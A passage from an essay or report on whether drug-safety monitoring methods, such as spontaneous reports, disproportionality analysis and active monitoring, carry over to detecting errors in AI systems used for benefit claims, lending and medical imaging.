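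The supplier is well placed to combine the complaints, but it has a reason to keep quiet. A regulator or an ombudsman could combine them instead. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes the general point that no single organisation can see every sign of harm.

When everyone uses the same AI model, there is no unaffected group left for comparison. Drug researchers can nearly always find one among similar people who don't take the drug. Williams and Scurrell (2026) warn in *The Watchtower Imperative* that market concentration spreads one model's errors to everyone at the same time.

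In lending, a shared model would make the selective labels problem worse. Normally a second bank can expose the first bank's mistake by lending to the refused applicant and being repaid. If both banks use the same model, both refuse the applicant, who may take the second refusal as confirmation of the first, and neither bank learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

A supplier can create a comparison group by updating in stages. If two of the ten agencies kept the old version for another month, auditors could compare their error rates with those of the other eight. The supplier can also run the old version on a sample of new claims and have people examine every case where the answers differ. Neither method would reveal a fault that both versions share. To find one, somebody has to decide a sample of claims independently.

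### Which methods transfer

How quickly an institution detects an AI error depends largely on whether the right answer is already in the file, as it is for most benefit claims, or will only be known from later events, which the decision itself may prevent anyone from observing.

| Method | Right answer in the file | Decision based on a prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spontaneous reports | Transfer, if letters state the facts used and staff add the system and version | Fail for most wrong refusals, which look like correct ones |
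| Disproportionality analysis | Transfers, if analysts can group complaints by version and supplier | Fails where reports fail |
| Standard coding | Transfers, with a new set of terms | Transfers, with a new set of terms |
| Causality assessment | Transfers, with replay instead of giving the drug again | Replay finds what changed the decision, but not whether it was wrong |
| Active monitoring | Transfers, with people re-deciding a random sample | Transfers only if the institution finds out what happens to some of the people it would refuse |

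Error reports will become scarcer as people leave the process. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that when AI alone reports normal chest X-rays, hospitals lose their usual check, which is to compare its reading with a radiologist's. Disproportionality analysis is less necessary where an agency has exact counts of its decisions, because the agency can compare complaints per 1,000 decisions, but it remains useful to an ombudsman who can't get those counts.

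Standard coding of AI errors needs new terms because the medical dictionary describes what happened to a patient's body. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* says that there is still no standard classification of AI incidents. Balendran and colleagues write that hospitals describe their data differently, and that a single hospital's codes may change when it replaces its computer system. The categories also have to be specific enough to be useful. The FDA sorts device reports into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and Babic and colleagues found that 91% of the reports on AI devices were malfunctions. An analyst would learn far more from a code for "ignored evidence in the file".

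When outcomes are missing, *TRIAGE* suggests actively monitoring substitutes, such as changes in the risks a model predicts, and checking groups separately because a steady average can hide a decline in one of them. The lender's model would pass these checks if it had refused people with irregular earnings from the start. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* extends algorithmovigilance to complaints and to people wrongly excluded. It also recommends deciding before launch who will respond to an alert and what would justify returning to an earlier version. Deciding this in advance might have shortened the two months the benefits agency took to restore its old model after recognising the fault.

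### Whether drug safety is the right model

Babic and colleagues give good reasons to doubt the analogy with drug harms. The FDA's scheme collects reports of devices that malfunction and could seriously hurt someone, but an AI fault may fit neither description. For example, a model may give very different results for two nearly identical patients, and nobody who sees only one of them would know. More than 98% of the reports on AI devices concerned fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for other devices. Two reports recorded deaths, both apparently unrelated to the device. Besides quarterly updates, Babic and colleagues consider replacing case reports altogether, perhaps with labels that state which patient groups a developer tested its device on.

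A critic could go further and question why an agency should copy a reporting system that typically misses 94% of reactions and takes years to recognise many of the rest. Drug regulators depend on reports because they can't rerun a patient's treatment or inspect every prescription, but an agency can replay its decisions and audit any of them. Financial auditing looks like a better model, because auditors examine a company's records whether or not anyone has complained. Williams and Scurrell list it as a precedent for outside oversight of AI, alongside aviation and drug safety.

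More complaint forms would do little to reveal wrong refusals that nobody can recognise. But drug safety monitoring also compares groups of people, as well as collecting reports. Danish researchers clarified the risk from semaglutide by comparing people who took it with people who didn't. Babic and colleagues find this kind of comparison missing from device reports. Williams and Scurrell consider drug monitoring the closest parallel for harms that build up over months, such as dependence on a chatbot companion, which an audit of individual answers could easily miss.

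Reports can also catch errors that audits miss. If the model's output reflects a mistaken reading of the law that the auditors share, an adviser at a charity may still object to it. An audit also needs access to the agency's files, and only the agency can open its logs unless a court or regulator forces it to. The adviser can write to the agency, an ombudsman or a newspaper without anyone's permission.
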